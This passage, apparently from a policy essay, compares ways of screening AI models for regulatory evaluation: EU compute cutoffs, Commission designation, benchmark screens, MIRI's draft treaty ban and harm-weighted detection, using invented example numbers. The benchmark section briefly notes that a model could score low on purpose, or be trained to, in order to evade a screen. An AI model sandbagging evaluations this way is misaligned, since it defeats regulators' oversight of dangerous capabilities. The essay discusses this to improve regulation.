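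The second route's advantage over a lower cutoff depends entirely on how well it selects dangerous models. Of the 56 models it brings in, six (11%) are dangerous, compared with 3% of the 196 that the lower cutoff adds and about 1% of all 865 models below the current cutoff. If the regulator picked 56 of the 865 at random, it would bring in fewer than one dangerous model on average. If the second route brought in 190 safe models along with the six dangerous ones, it would give the same results as the lower cutoff but require more administrative work.

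A lower cutoff also has practical advantages not shown in the table. It applies automatically, even before training starts, and developers can anticipate it. A second route usually requires somebody to notice a model first.

### Designation in Europe

European law has had a second route, designation by the European Commission, since its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to *Recital 111*, an introductory passage of the AI Act, the Commission can consider not only training data and user numbers but also a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says elsewhere that either of these can be decisive.

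As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced that it had designated any model below the cutoff, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Unless it has made designations without announcing them, the European system has so far worked as the first row of the table describes.

One reason may be that the panel of scientists meant to raise alerts started late. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on these alerts until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before it was due to gain those powers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of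 Independent Experts*). The panel has 60 members (community.era.gv.at, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026) and held its second regular meeting on 23 November.

The legal test also limits which models the European Commission can designate. A model that matches last year's best may be dangerous without having capabilities equivalent to this year's best, and the Commission would then have to show that its impact is equivalent. A narrow biological tool may not count as a general-purpose model, in which case it could not be designated however dangerous it was. Some criteria are also hard to apply early. The number of users is known only after release, and a capability evaluation, which the Commission also lists as possible grounds, requires that someone has already chosen the model for testing.

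A regulator could improve its selection by looking for models that perform unusually well for their compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre. Their aim is to catch developers who under-report their compute, but the method would also find efficient models whose developers reported honestly. DeepSeek-V3.2 would be an obvious candidate because it nearly matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a hundredth of the compute.

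### Raising the cutoff to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute cutoff should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 captures too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. France and Germany also wanted a higher cutoff, to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

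The main argument is about capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that enforces the rules had 36 people in July 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. With 36 people, the unit would have about one person for every two models at the lower cutoff and three for every two at the higher. Erben and colleagues' forecasts are far less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026.

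Judging by the table, the proposal seems worse than the present design, because the higher cutoff finds nine fewer dangerous models. Even a perfect evaluation would find only 30, since no more than that would reach the evaluators, and the present design already finds 36.

But the table assumes that the regulator has the resources to run every evaluation in full. If it has enough for only 49 full evaluations and spreads them evenly over the 135 models above the present cutoff, each model gets 36% of the usual effort. Under Bova and colleagues' theory, in which doubling the effort squares the chance of a miss, evaluators would then miss 43% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. They would find about 23, fewer than the 27 they would find with the higher cutoff. The higher cutoff finds more dangerous models until the regulator has resources for about 77 full evaluations. The theory probably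 overstates the benefit of extra effort, so the actual break-even point may be lower.

A regulator short of staff could also keep the present cutoff and fully evaluate only the 49 models with the most compute, which would find the same 27. Raising the legal cutoff would then detect no more models, though it would spare 86 developers the legal duties. Those duties matter in Europe because providers must evaluate their own models. Staffing limits how many evaluations the AI Office can check or repeat, but a higher cutoff would also remove the developers' own evaluations of models between the two cutoffs.

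The proposal is much stronger if the models between the two cutoffs are harmless. Suppose that all 86 of them are safe, rather than ten being dangerous as in the example, perhaps because society has learned to defend itself against what they can do, as Erben and colleagues suggest may happen. Then 40 of the 1,000 models are dangerous, and both cutoffs flag 30 of them. Both designs find 27 of those 30, but the higher cutoff requires 49 evaluations instead of 135 and produces about four false alarms instead of 21. There would then be no reason to keep the lower cutoff. But to check that the models between the cutoffs are safe, the regulator would need evaluations of them, which the proposed rule would no longer require.

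Another difficulty is the study's projection that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year. GPT-5 (about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and most of Anthropic's recent frontier models do not appear to have passed 10^26 FLOP, so the proposed cutoff would miss some of the models it was meant to identify.

Erben and colleagues also consider a cutoff that is always one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cutoff would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, just low enough to flag GPT-5. They worry that such a cutoff would make planning harder for developers, and that a leading company could shift it by choosing what to disclose. The cutoff would also not account for better algorithms.

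They respond to the risk of missed models by saying that the cutoff "does not need to be perfect" because the Commission can designate models below it. In the example, raising the cutoff leaves 20 dangerous models unflagged. To match the 36 that the present design detects, the Commission would have to designate at least ten of those 20, which is a lot given that it does not appear to have used this power yet. Exactly ten would be enough only if all of them came from between the two cutoffs.

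### Evaluating every model

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, defends two-stage rules against critics who would judge models by their capabilities alone. It argues that a regulator would then have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. Under a two-stage rule, only the largest developers have to run the tests. The article concedes that some dangerous models would escape testing, but considers this loss small compared with the cost of thousands of needless evaluations.

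The example supports this argument. Evaluating all 1,000 models would raise the ceiling to 100% and find 41 dangerous models, but it would also produce about 36 false alarms. It would take 865 more evaluations than the present design to find five more dangerous models, or 173 for each. The extra evaluations might still be worthwhile if one missed model could cause a catastrophe.

However, the regulator can find some of those five models without evaluating everything. The second route finds three of them with 56 evaluations. Transformer mentions a similar approach in some versions of California's vetoed bill, which would have covered models with capabilities like those of models above the cutoff. It calls this clause a "fudge" but accepts it as a way to deal with reasoning models that need less training compute.

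The article also proposes raising the cutoff in steps. Regulators would test models at GPT-5's level and, if they found nothing dangerous, raise the cutoff above it. This is reasonable if dangerous abilities appear first in the models with the most compute, as the article argues they will. The approach also requires a sensitive evaluation, because missing a single dangerous model could lead the regulator to stop testing a whole class of models. Under the article's rule, OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5's reasoning model in biology would have been a reason not to raise the cutoff.

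### Benchmark scores as the first stage

A benchmark screen sends every model that scores above a set level to the evaluators. It can catch capable models that used little compute, and missing these models is the main weakness of a compute cutoff. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' small sample, a benchmark screen sent every capable model to the evaluators, though the same benchmark helped define "capable".

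The detection ceiling here is the share of dangerous models that score high enough on the benchmark. A specialised biological tool might fail a test of general knowledge, and a capable model can fail because of how someone ran the test, as DeepSeek-R1 did in that sample. A model could also score low on purpose, or its developer could train it to, and either would be much easier than hiding a large training run.

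Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark screen flags 38 of the 40 dangerous models above the compute cutoff and six of the ten below it. If it replaced the compute screen, the ceiling would be 88%. If the regulator evaluated every model that either screen flagged, the ceiling would be 92%, because the compute screen catches the two dangerous models above the cutoff that the benchmark screen misses.

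Used in this way, the benchmark is a second route. If it also selects 50 safe models below the cutoff, the results match the last row of the table, with the added cost of running the benchmark on 865 models. The lower cutoff requires 140 more evaluations than the second route, so the benchmark is cheaper if one run costs less than about 16% of a full evaluation (140/865). An automated test could easily cost less than that.

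### A ban without evaluation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European cutoff. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP for further training after the first run.

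The ban would apply without requiring an evaluation to confirm that a model was dangerous. MIRI reasons that no one knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could lead to human extinction. Even one dangerous model missed by an evaluation might be too many, and testing a model after it has been trained might be too late.

The example's lower cutoff can represent such a ban. If developers could not train any model above it, 46 of the 50 dangerous models would never exist, which is the full 92% ceiling because no evaluator can wrongly clear a model. But the ban would also stop 285 safe models, so only 14% of those stopped would be dangerous. Compared with evaluating the same 331 models, the ban stops seven more dangerous ones and about 262 more safe ones. It is therefore the better choice if missing a dangerous model does more than about 37 times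 as much harm as blocking a safe one. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger will think the ratio is far higher, but someone who expects mostly limited harm from misuse could reasonably prefer the evaluations.

Dangerous models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP could still escape the ban. Microsoft's Phi-4, which used slightly less than that amount, outscored GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some benchmarks, reasoning models do as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. Other parts of the treaty address these gaps. It would restrict research into better algorithms, and its limit on later training would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reasoning training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

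The limit on unmonitored chips would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Erben and colleagues give an H100's rated speed as close to 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold at 10^22. The limit would therefore make secret training above the ban very slow, but leave small unapproved runs fairly easy.

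Proposed treaties differ widely on where a ban should begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that set a limit: MIRI's at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists proposals for cutoffs as low as 10^21. The highest of these limits is a million times the lowest, which suggests that the evidence does little to settle the choice. A strict ban would also make it harder to gather better evidence, because nobody could train the models that might show whether the limit was right.

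### Weighting by harm

All these comparisons count every dangerous model equally, but missed models may do less harm than caught ones because models below the cutoff are generally weaker. A regulator who misses ten barely dangerous models might still have prevented nearly all of the harm.

The ceiling can take this into account. Give each dangerous model a weight equal to the harm it would be expected to do if nobody caught it. Then

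harm-weighted ceiling = harm from dangerous models that reach evaluation / harm from all dangerous models

The earlier proof still holds when harm is measured instead of the number of models, so weighting by harm changes the upper limit but cannot remove it.

The table shows the ceiling and then the harm-weighted sensitivity of the whole procedure under three sets of invented weights. In the second column of figures, the 30 dangerous models above the higher cutoff each have a weight of 10, the ten between the two cutoffs a weight of 3, and the ten below the present cutoff a weight of 1. The last column reverses these weights.

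| Design | Equal harm | Larger models do more harm | Smaller models do more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cutoff | 60%, 54% | 88%, 79% | 19%, 17% |
| Present cutoff | 80%, 72% | 97%, 87% | 38%, 34% |
| Present cutoff plus second route | 92%, 78% | 99%, 88% | 75%, 53% |

The case for raising the cutoff is much stronger if larger models do more harm. The higher cutoff then prevents 79% of the harm with 49 evaluations, compared with 87% and 135 evaluations for the present cutoff. The second route adds less than one percentage point, so it may not be worth the effort.

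Harm depends on how a model is released as well as on its capability. A company that keeps a large model on its own computers can monitor users, add safeguards and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a small model's weights, anyone can run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. In Epoch AI's data, all the o1-level models below the European cutoff had published weights. If such models did more harm than the large ones, the present design would prevent only about a third of the total harm, and the second route would be well worth having.

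Erben and colleagues offer another reason to expect less harm from smaller models. An ability usually appears first in the models with the most compute, so society has time to prepare before it spreads to smaller ones. This argument is plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch once a large model has found them, but less convincing for biological weapons, where better defences may take many years. Using the same harm weights for every kind of danger could therefore be misleading.

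### The information a screen provides

Another objection is that, besides selecting models for testing, a regulator can also use a compute screen to learn who is training large models, how quickly their number is growing and when evaluators will be needed. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice three to four weeks before training begins, a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. They point out that if evaluators need four weeks to prepare, notice has to arrive at least four weeks before the model is ready.

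Counts of detected models leave out this benefit. In the example, evaluators wrongly clear four dangerous models and nobody examines another ten. All fourteen count as missed, although the regulator could respond much faster if one of the four caused an accident.

This information comes mainly from models above the cutoff, so it has the same gap as the detection figures. A regulator can narrow the gap with little added burden by requiring reports from more developers than it requires evaluations from. Europe already does this to some extent. Providers of general-purpose models, a category that usually starts at 10^23 FLOP, must record their training compute and give the figures to the AI Office on request. However, the European Commission notes that open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt, which could leave out some of the efficient models for which a second route is most needed.

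Separate cutoffs for reporting and evaluation would also make a higher evaluation cutoff less risky. Suppose the regulator in the example evaluated only the 49 models above the higher cutoff but still required reports on all 135 above the present one. It would then have a list of the 86 models in between, of which ten, or 12%, are dangerous. If it evaluated 40 of these at random, it would find about four more dangerous models, for a total of 31 from 89 evaluations. If benchmark scores or incident reports helped it choose the 40, it could find up to nine more, as many as it finds under the present design by evaluating all 86.
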